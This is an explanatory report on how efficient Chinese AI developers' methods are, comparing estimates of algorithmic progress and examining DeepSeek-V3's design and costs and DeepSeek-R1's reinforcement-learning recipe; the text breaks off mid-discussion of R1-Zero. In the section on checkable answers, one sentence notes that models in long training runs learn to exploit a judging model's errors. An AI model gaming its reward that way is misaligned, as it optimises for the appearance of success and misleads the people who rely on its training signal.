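# How good Chinese AI developers' algorithmic improvements are, and what they imply for future progress

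## What algorithmic progress is and how it is measured

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach a given capability with less compute. The other main way to get better models is to use more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, names compute, algorithms and data as the inputs behind progress at the frontier, meaning the most capable publicly released models at a given date. According to the report, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

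Chinese developers cannot count on that kind of growth. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. It has changed the rules several times, but Chinese firms still have much less computing power than the leading American ones. To keep up, they will have to make up some of the difference with better methods, and how much they can make up depends on how large the efficiency gains are.

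The best-known Chinese AI developers are DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund; Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models; and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company behind the Qwen models. Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent also train large models. Outsiders can inspect much of this work because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have released many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, along with technical reports on how they built them.

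### Training compute and efficiency gains

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts these parameters. In pre-training, the model learns to predict large bodies of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and reasoning, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

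Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pre-training there is a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in per training token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model processes the token, and about four more happen when the training procedure works out how to correct the parameters. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

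This calculation needs an adjustment for many recent models because they are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters, those used for any one token. Training a mixture of experts with 200 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active, takes the same 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP as training the model above. A conventional ("dense") model with 200 billion parameters would take ten times as much compute.

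An efficiency gain is the factor by which a method or model cuts the compute needed for a fixed result. Suppose a better recipe brings the 20-billion-parameter model to the same test score after 5 trillion tokens. Training now takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, half the former amount, so the gain is 2×. The developer can train the same model with half the compute, or use the original 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the new recipe and get a model as good as the old recipe would have produced with 2.4 × 10²⁴. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains made since some reference date, which in the second case is 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, measured relative to the old recipe.

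The formula covers one pre-training run. It leaves out post-training, failed runs and the experiments that led to the training recipe. It also leaves out the compute used for any other model whose outputs went into the training data, which can make a model seem to have needed far less compute than it did.

### Testing one component at a time

There are two ways to measure how large a gain is. The cleaner one is an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component and holds everything else fixed, so any difference in the results must come from that component. A researcher trains a model with and without the component, using the same compute, and compares the results. To express the difference as an efficiency gain, the researcher measures how much compute each version needs to reach the same prediction error on unseen text. An outsider would have to train the model again to run an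 ablation, so most full-size ablations of a laboratory's methods come from the laboratory itself.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran ablations of this sort on a small transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They varied the activation functions, the encoding of word positions, the normalization, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters during training). Most of these changes were worth less than 2× each. With all the changes together, the modern recipe beat an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, by 7.9×, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×. Because the components overlap, multiplying the separate gains in a developer's technical report will probably overstate the gain for the whole model.

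Ablations also have limits. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments of Gundlach and colleagues had 29 million parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions, and some gains grow with training compute. Data is hard to test this way because prediction error depends on the text the model has to predict. Counting operations also misses some improvements. FlashAttention, a widely used way of arranging the computation on the chip, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, and several other changes mainly keep long training runs from failing.

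A claim that a model is "ten times more efficient" means little unless one knows which model it is being compared with. Gundlach and colleagues take a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers and compute the efficiency gain over an LSTM at each size. That gain grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over a dense transformer of the same date stays constant at 2×.

### Comparing released models over time

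The alternative to ablation is to collect models that developers have already released, note their training compute and test results, and measure how much the compute needed for a given result falls each year. This method captures everything developers changed, including changes they never described. But it measures progress only indirectly, as the part of the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, economists' measure of productivity growth, which is the part of output growth that labour and capital do not explain. In both cases, errors in measuring the other quantities distort the estimate of progress.

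The standard historical figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. A, B, α and β are constants. To account for algorithmic progress, the researchers replaced N and D with "effective" values that rise exponentially with the calendar year. In the equation, a model from 2020 is then equivalent to a bigger model from 2015 with more training text. They fitted versions of this equation to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how fast the effective values grew. The compute needed to reach a fixed error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence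 interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8.4), or 2.7, each year, which most later writers round to 3×.

At this rate, the total gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000×. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues are cautious about that number because no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×. They also found that growth in compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance, more than algorithms did.

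The equation assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date, a weakness that bears directly on Chinese developers. Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026), first author of the 2024 study, concedes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this assumption is "clearly false", and reports a calculation by the economist Parker Whitfill that the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability differs by up to 61× between laboratories, so a single yearly rate averages over large differences.

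### Newer and faster estimates

Prediction error on Wikipedia text was a reasonable measure in 2018, but it is a poor one for models that write software and solve olympiad problems. Benchmarks (standard tests) suited to these models are useful for only a year or two before the best models score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. Its statistical model gives each of 179 language models a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, chosen so that the difference between them best predicts the test results.

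They then related capability C to training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and the constant b represents the quality of a model's methods and data. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that share the same training recipe. The researchers had enough data on only three such families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing that increase by k and taking the exponential gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by an estimated factor of 6 each year.

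That central figure depends heavily on the slope used. It would be 4× a year with the slope from LLaMA 2 alone and 20× with the slope from LLaMA 3.1 alone. The estimate rises as k falls, because compute then explains less of the improvement and everything else explains more. The full range is 1× to 50×. When Ho, Denain and colleagues followed the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable ones, they got about 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

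*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives even higher figures. It is an analysis by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher chose a series of scores on a general index of benchmarks. For each score, he took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it and kept each one that needed less training compute than any before it. The slope of the line through those models is the yearly rate at which the compute needed for that score fell. The median rate was 16× a year, and an average that gave more weight to scores with more models was about 60×.

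Some of the individual slopes are not believable. One slope of about 30,000× a year comes from a line that starts with Grok 3, which the American company xAI trained with a great deal of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less. The gap reflects how much compute xAI used, not a tenfold improvement in the state of the art that week. Such outliers barely affect a median, so the median of 16× is more trustworthy than the 60× figure. Scher's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

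| Estimate | Models | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pre-training only; prediction error on text | 3× (about 2× to 6×) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | Scored on 38 benchmarks | Mostly pre-training; no distilled models | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most efficient models | The same | The same | 9× (3× to 40×) |
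| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up by any means, post-training and distillation included | 16× to 60× |

### Why the rates differ

Part of the spread is noise, but the estimates also measure different things. Pushing the frontier forward means getting more capability out of a given amount of compute than anyone has before. Catching up means reaching a level that someone else has already reached, which is easier because the follower knows the goal is attainable and may know roughly how the leader got there. The leader may also have used more compute than necessary. Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify, while MIRI reasonably kept them in because distillation is an option followers have.

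Post-training, which the 2024 study deliberately excluded, accounts for more of the gap. Much of the improvement since late 2024 has come from reasoning models, which learn in post-training to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10× on some benchmarks. Comparing finished models' benchmark scores captures this gain, but it may also capture gains from tuning models to the benchmarks themselves.

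How good a laboratory looks depends on which rate it is compared with. If a Chinese model matches a year-old American one with a tenth of the training compute, that 10× gain looks remarkable against the historical rate of 3×, at more than three times the trend. Against a catch-up rate of 16×, it is slightly slower than the field as a whole. Catch-up is the fairer standard for a developer that is matching an existing level, and the 3× figure, which people quote most, makes such a developer look better than it should.

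These estimates are all uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess for all of training is about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, reported that published estimates ranged from 3× to 60×. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) found that estimates of efficiency progress still differed by an order of magnitude.

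### Whether better data counts

Researchers also disagree about what the remainder consists of. Anson Ho compares GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, but its engineering does not look different enough from GPT-2's to explain a gain that large. A few changes whose benefit grows with scale may explain some of it. The other possible explanation is better data.

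Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, and increasingly to text that other models write for training. Millidge grants that changes to the models themselves have begun to matter more, citing the Muon optimizer and DeepSeek's redesign of the attention mechanism. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment to separate the effects of model and data changes. They compared the GPT-2 recipe with that of OLMo 2, a recent open model, and a 2019 dataset of about 9 billion tokens with a far larger and better-filtered one from 2025. The change in data accounted for most of the improvement, but they call it naive to conclude that the work on models in those years was much less important.

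The 2024 study cannot settle this, because its equation does not distinguish better text from better use of the same text. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. This is practical for judging a laboratory from outside, because you can seldom tell from a released model which of them reduced the compute it needed. But the combined measure does not show who produced the data improvements. A laboratory that trains on answers from a rival's model owes part of its gain to that rival, unlike one that filters web text with a better classifier.

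### Cheaper training, cheaper running and higher capability

So far, this section has discussed savings in training a model to a fixed level of capability. Reports about Chinese models often confuse these savings with changes in the price of using the models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) shows how easily that happens. Epoch AI's historical rate is a halving every eight months, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the current rate was about 4× a year. A study of prices found a similar rate of about 3× a year, but it measured the cost of running models, so it doesn't independently confirm the other two figures.

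A developer trains a model once but pays for every token it generates. A method that shrinks the KV cache, the memory of earlier tokens that a model keeps while it generates text, can therefore cut the cost of serving users without doing much to cut the cost of training. List prices are a poor measure of such gains. According to figures collected by Tadepalli, the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. Those falls also reflect cheaper hardware and changes in what companies choose to charge. In addition, a developer can train a small model for much longer than would be efficient and recover the expense when the model is used. When the effects of hardware and competition are removed as far as possible, better algorithms account for a fall of about 3× a year.

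Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's earlier Qwen2.5-72B with roughly a tenth of the training compute, but it costs more to use. The newer model, released seven and a half months later, is a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters, while the older one is a dense model with 72 billion. MIRI uses the pair to check its estimate of the catch-up rate, which they fit well. The two models have similar prices per token, but the newer one generates many more tokens because it reasons before it answers.

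Reaching a given level of capability with less compute is different from reaching a higher level, and distillation shows the difference most clearly. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the performance of BERT, a Google language model, for about 3% of BERT's training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT, from which DistilBERT was distilled. Google also could not have used distillation to build a model with thirty times BERT's effective compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, but does not by itself make a more capable one possible. A developer that matches last year's best model with a small fraction of the compute may therefore still be unable to build next year's.

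## DeepSeek-V3 and training with a tenth of the compute

DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight mixture of experts, on 26 December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. On most benchmarks it matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta had released five months earlier. Training V3 took about a tenth of the compute used for Llama, and reportedly cost about $5.6 million. That figure drew wide attention a month later, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia fell about 17%.

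Much of V3's design came from DeepSeek-V2, which DeepSeek released in May 2024. V2 had 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens. V2 had a compressed KV cache and many small experts. For V3, DeepSeek kept both, nearly tripled the number of parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It also changed how the model spreads work among its experts, did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and trained the model to predict more than one token ahead.

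### A smaller KV cache

For every token, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens to determine how much weight to give each earlier value. The KV cache stores those keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step. V3 runs 128 of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel, and each head's key and value have 128 numbers each. With standard attention, it would have to store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers.

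Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version instead. The model multiplies each token's internal representation h by one matrix to get a short vector c, and derives the keys k and values v from c with two more:

c = W₁h, k = W₂c, v = W₃c

The model learns all three matrices in training. In V3, c has 512 numbers. During generation, the model can merge W₂ and W₃ into neighbouring matrices and work on c directly, without computing the full keys and values. This shortcut conflicts with the usual way of encoding word positions, which rotates each key by an angle that depends on its position in the text. DeepSeek therefore put the position information into a separate key of 64 numbers that all the heads share. V3 stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token and layer, 57 times fewer than standard attention would need.

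The saving over competing models is smaller, because they had already moved away from standard attention. Llama 3.1 405B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from DeepSeek itself, gives the cache per token as 70 KB for V3, 327 KB for Qwen and 516 KB for Llama. V3's cache is therefore 4.7 times smaller than Qwen's and 7.3 times smaller than Llama's.

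V2's 93.3% smaller cache, the most quoted figure, also depends on the baseline. DeepSeek's V2 report compares V2 with the company's previous 67-billion-parameter model, which used grouped-query attention, and part of the saving comes from storing each cached number in fewer bits. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the 93.3% as a saving over standard attention, but that saving would be about 98% in the same model.

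In DeepSeek's ablations for V2, latent attention did better than standard attention. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, find this surprising because the compressed matrices can hold less information. They suspect that the separate position key is responsible, but DeepSeek published no ablation of that key, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they are right.

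Latent attention also makes the model do more arithmetic as it generates text. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of V3 once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) calculates that V3's cache is 2.7 to 4.7 times smaller than those of several grouped-query models, but could not show a benefit in practice because of problems with the software for running latent attention. In any case, a smaller cache does little to explain V3's low training compute.

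### Many small experts

The experts matter more for training. In a conventional mixture of experts, a layer might have 16 experts and send each token to two of them, which allows 120 combinations. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) proposed splitting each expert into four smaller ones and sending each token to eight of the resulting 64. The amount of arithmetic per token stays the same, but there are about 4.4 billion possible combinations, so each expert can specialize more narrowly. The paper also proposed setting aside some shared experts that process every token. These learn what all text has in common, so the other experts don't each have to learn it.

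DeepSeek compared a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts of this design with its own dense 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. The mixture of experts did about as well with roughly 40% of the computation, a gain of 2.5×. This is one of the more useful comparisons DeepSeek has published, because the laboratory and the data were the same for both models. V3 takes the design further, using 5.5% of its parameters for each token, down from 8.9% in V2. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has one shared expert and 256 others, of which eight are active for any token.

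Such models tend to send most tokens to a few experts. The rest then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually counter this by adding an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use, to the quantity that training minimizes. V2 had three such penalties, according to *The DeepSeek Series* (Mohanty, 2025). But the penalty conflicts with the goal of predicting text well. *OLMoE* (2024), a paper on an open American mixture of experts, reports that the penalty helped compared with no balancing, but that the researchers wanted to remove it because it forces the model to use all its experts about equally.

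DeepSeek's alternative directly adjusts how the model chooses experts. For each token, V3 gives every expert a score, adds a small correction to each score, and picks the eight experts with the highest totals. After each training step, the training program lowers the correction for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. The correction affects only which experts the model picks. The original scores still determine how much each chosen expert contributes.

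In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), DeepSeek's researchers tested this method on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. It lowered prediction error and made use of the experts more even. For the V3 report, DeepSeek (2024) repeated the comparison on a model with 229 billion parameters. Prediction error fell from 0.656 to 0.652 bits per byte. The score on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, rose from 70.7% to 74.5%, while the score on MMLU, which tests broad knowledge, fell from 68.3% to 67.2%. Overall, the improvement is real but small. V3 also keeps a weak penalty against extreme imbalance within a single text, so the name "auxiliary-loss-free" is not quite accurate.

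### 8-bit training and multi-token prediction

Most developers at the time trained with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers take half the memory, and Nvidia's Hopper chips can multiply them up to twice as fast, but they cover a much narrower range of values. If one number in a large block is unusually big, scaling the block to fit it pushes the small numbers towards zero. To reduce this error when training with 8-bit numbers, DeepSeek gave every group of 128 numbers, or every 128-by-128 block, its own scale. It added up the results at 32-bit precision and left the most sensitive parts of the model at their original precision. In its tests, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's.

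The saving from training in 8 bits, like the saving from FlashAttention, does not show up in FLOP counts. According to Patel and colleagues, leading American laboratories had already been training in 8 bits for some time, so the technique did not set DeepSeek apart from its strongest competitors.

Multi-token prediction adds a small module that predicts the token after next. This gives the model more to learn from each stretch of text, and DeepSeek can discard the module after training. In an ablation on a 229-billion-parameter model, the score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 44.5% to 53.7%, but the test has only 164 problems, so the model solved just 15 more. MMLU fell by about a point. Prediction error fell only from 0.658 to 0.657 bits per byte, so the gain is close to zero on the usual measure, which is how much compute a method saves in reaching the same error. Wang and Kantarcioglu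 add that the ablation leaves out the extra training time the module takes.

DeepSeek can also keep the module to speed up generation. The module drafts the second token, and the main model checks the draft. DeepSeek found that the main model accepted 85% to 90% of the drafts, which made generation 1.8 times as fast.

### The comparison with Llama

V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens). The same formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. That is about 11.5 times as much. The formula leaves out some of attention's arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues include it and get 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama. Multiplying these by the token counts makes the ratio a little over 10.

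| Base model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training FLOP | MMLU | MATH | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 78.4 | 43.4 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 84.4 | 49.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 85.0 | 54.4 | 71.9 |
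| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 87.1 | 61.6 | 82.9 |

The scores come from DeepSeek, which tested all four models before post-training. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and TriviaQA contains factual questions. These scores are the right ones to compare with pre-training compute, because during post-training V3 also learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's own reasoning models.

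The ratio of chip time is nearly the same. Meta used 30.8 million GPU hours and DeepSeek used 2.7 million for pre-training, so both got about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations out of each GPU hour. That is unimpressive for DeepSeek, which used 8-bit arithmetic that should be up to twice as fast. DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as Nvidia's H100 but has slower links between chips. A mixture of experts depends heavily on those links, because a token's eight experts are usually on different chips. The whole run lasted about 55 days, and Epoch AI calculates that sending every token to its experts just once could take 11 days on DeepSeek's network. Training needs several such exchanges.

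DeepSeek avoided much of this delay by moving data while the chips did other arithmetic, and by steering tokens towards experts on nearby chips. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the chips ran at about 23% of their theoretical speed during training. V3 was cheap to train because it needed far fewer operations than Llama, and the hardware engineering kept delays from cancelling out that advantage.

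Ordinary progress and sparse design explain part of the 11.5×. The two models came out five months apart, and at the historical rate of 3× a year, five months of progress would give 3^(5/12), or about 1.6×. Sparse design accounts for perhaps another 2× to 2.5×. Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage of a mixture of experts over a dense transformer at 2×, and DeepSeek's own comparison implies 2.5×. That leaves about 3× to 3.5× unexplained. If progress is instead 10× a year, which is Anson Ho's guess for all of training, five months would give 2.6×, leaving only about 2× unexplained.

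This split is rough and probably understates the remainder. The yearly rate already includes some of the field's move to mixtures of experts, so the split counts part of the gain from that move twice. V3 also scored higher than Llama, so its full gain is more than 11.5×.

Llama was not the state of the art in efficiency, so the comparison with it doesn't show that DeepSeek was three times better than the state of the art. Meta chose a plain dense design because it expected training to be more stable. Qwen2.5-72B, which is also dense, came out two months after Llama and used a fifth of the training compute, yet it scored slightly higher on MMLU and clearly higher on MATH. It did much worse on TriviaQA, so some of its advantage may reflect training data chosen for mathematics. Still, a dense model could achieve most of V3's efficiency gain over Llama.

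V3 looks much more ordinary when compared with Qwen. It used 2.4 times less compute, while three months of progress at 3× a year (1.3×) and a 2× gain from sparse design would together predict a 2.6× reduction. So V3's higher scores are the only sign that it beat the trend, and nobody knows how much more compute Alibaba would have needed to match them.

A comparison with the best American models would be even better, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their training compute, which is largely why people use Llama for comparison. The closest to a disclosure is in Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, where he writes that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost "a few $10M's" to train. At $2 per GPU hour, Llama 3.1 405B cost about $62 million. If Amodei's figure is right, Anthropic had probably trained a stronger model than Llama for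 less money, half a year before V3. Meta itself switched to mixtures of experts with Llama 4 in April 2025.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek calculated its cost from the GPU hours it used, which were 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million hours comes to $5.576 million. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated the figure. If anything, the low utilization suggests that a model of this design could have cost less.

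The report says the sum excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". The sum also leaves out salaries and the training of the reasoning model whose outputs were used in V3's post-training. The Interconnects article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that the pre-training experiments alone took two to four times the reported compute, or roughly $11 million to $22 million at the same rental price. It also estimates that running DeepSeek for a year costs closer to $500 million.

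Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, an outside firm, give still larger estimates of about 50,000 Hopper chips, $1.6 billion spent on servers and $944 million to operate them. DeepSeek shares the chips with the hedge fund it grew out of, which also uses them for trading. Amodei values the same number of chips at about $1 billion, but he takes the chip count from SemiAnalysis, so his figure does not corroborate theirs.

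None of these larger sums is the cost of V3, because the chips last for years and serve many projects. Early coverage mistakenly compared the cost of one training run in China with the whole budget of an American company. A single training run cost $5.6 million for V3, about $62 million for Llama and a few tens of millions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei thinks DeepSeek was "not vastly different from US AI labs" in total spending.

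### An exceptional advance or a point on the trend

Some informed observers thought V3 was exceptional. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had made innovations that leading laboratories had not yet achieved, and that it was the first to reach this combination of cost and capability. Interconnects called V3 extremely good for the compute it used, and probably better than some closed models.

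A separate Epoch AI article on algorithmic progress and spending takes the opposite view. It accepts that V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the compute but calls this "not highly unusual", because algorithmic progress has historically cut the compute needed by about 3× a year. At that rate, however, a tenfold saving takes about two years, and these models were released five months apart. The conclusion is easier to defend by arguing that Llama was inefficient for its date.

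Amodei avoids this problem by comparing V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. At his rate of 4× a year, a model that kept up with the trend should cost three to four times less than American models developed a year earlier. He also estimates that V3 is worse than those models by the equivalent of about 2× in compute, a figure he considers generous to DeepSeek. Together, these factors would make it normal for V3 to cost about 8× less, and he concludes that V3 was on trend "at best".

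His dates make the test a little harder for him. He puts V3 seven to ten months behind Sonnet, which at 4× a year implies a saving of 2.2× to 3.2×. Multiplying by the 2× for lower quality gives an expected saving of about 4.5× to 6.3×. V3 is on trend if Sonnet cost between $25 million and $35 million, and ahead of it if Sonnet cost more. A Sonnet cost of "a few $10M's" is compatible with both.

The allowance for the difference in quality between the models matters just as much. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, it beat the trend as long as Sonnet cost more than about $18 million to train. In DeepSeek's tests of the finished models, V3 was well ahead on competition mathematics but solved 42.0% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, against Sonnet's 50.8%. Amodei runs a competing company and wrote the essay to argue for export controls, so his unpublished numbers deserve some caution.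 But he called V3's innovations "genuine and impressive" and singled out the KV cache and the mixture of experts.

The evidence suggests that V3's efficiency was close to the trend. V3 was several times more efficient than Meta's best model, somewhat more efficient than one would expect from Alibaba's best model, and probably no more efficient than the best American models. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek remained about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency, but this is also a judgement, because it was made without figures for those laboratories' training compute.

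Although DeepSeek-V3 was on trend, it showed that a company with 2,048 export-grade chips could train a model close to the frontier. Epoch AI expects latent attention, the new load balancing and shared experts to improve performance even in training runs of unprecedented scale. But DeepSeek published all three methods, so American laboratories with many more chips could use them too.

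## DeepSeek-R1 and the rapid reproduction of reasoning models

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, less than four weeks after V3. Like other reasoning models, R1 answers only after writing a long chain of thought, in which it tries approaches, checks steps and corrects mistakes. Turning V3's base model into R1 took only about 5% as much chip time as training V3. On most published tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, even though OpenAI had kept o1's training method secret.

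### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The full o1 followed on 5 December. R1 came 130 days after o1-preview and 46 days after o1. DeepSeek had a working reasoning model even sooner. V3, released in December, had learned from an early version of R1 built on the older V2.5.

The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), described the method in general terms and reported the results. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to improve the model's chain of thought. Accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think about each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o averaged 9.3%, o1-preview 44.6% and o1 74.4%.

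OpenAI did not disclose the learning algorithm, the training problems, the base model or the amount of compute. It published a few examples of o1-preview's reasoning but hid the raw chains of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Hiding them made commercial sense, because a fairly small amount of training on chains of thought can turn a base model into a competent reasoner, as Epoch AI pointed out after R1's release. Competitors knew that reinforcement learning worked at scale, but they had to find a working recipe themselves.

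### Checkable answers and GRPO

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a *Nature* paper by the company's researchers, gives the fullest account of DeepSeek's recipe. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without the usual first step of post-training, in which a model imitates worked examples. R1-Zero worked on problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. For a mathematics problem, the program compared the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem it ran the model's code on test cases. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. DeepSeek didn't use another model to judge R1-Zero's work on these problems because, in long training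 runs, models learn to exploit a judge's errors.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, turns these rewards into changes to the model. The model writes a group of answers to each question (16 in R1-Zero's case), and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. The advantage of an answer is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

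Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If three of the four answers were correct, each correct one would have an advantage of only 0.58, so a correct answer counts for more on problems the model rarely solves.

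The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. This takes a lot of memory and compute. The prediction is also difficult, because a reasoning model may later reject what it wrote at the start. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

GRPO uses less compute than PPO, but it doesn't seem to produce much better models. In DeepSeek's tests on a 16-billion-parameter model, reported in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, PPO did far worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close after tuning. In a small comparison in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on an arithmetic puzzle, GRPO scored 0.575 and PPO 0.567.

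### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions and 512 answers in total. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over many attempts. It also wrote much longer answers as training went on, without being told to, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

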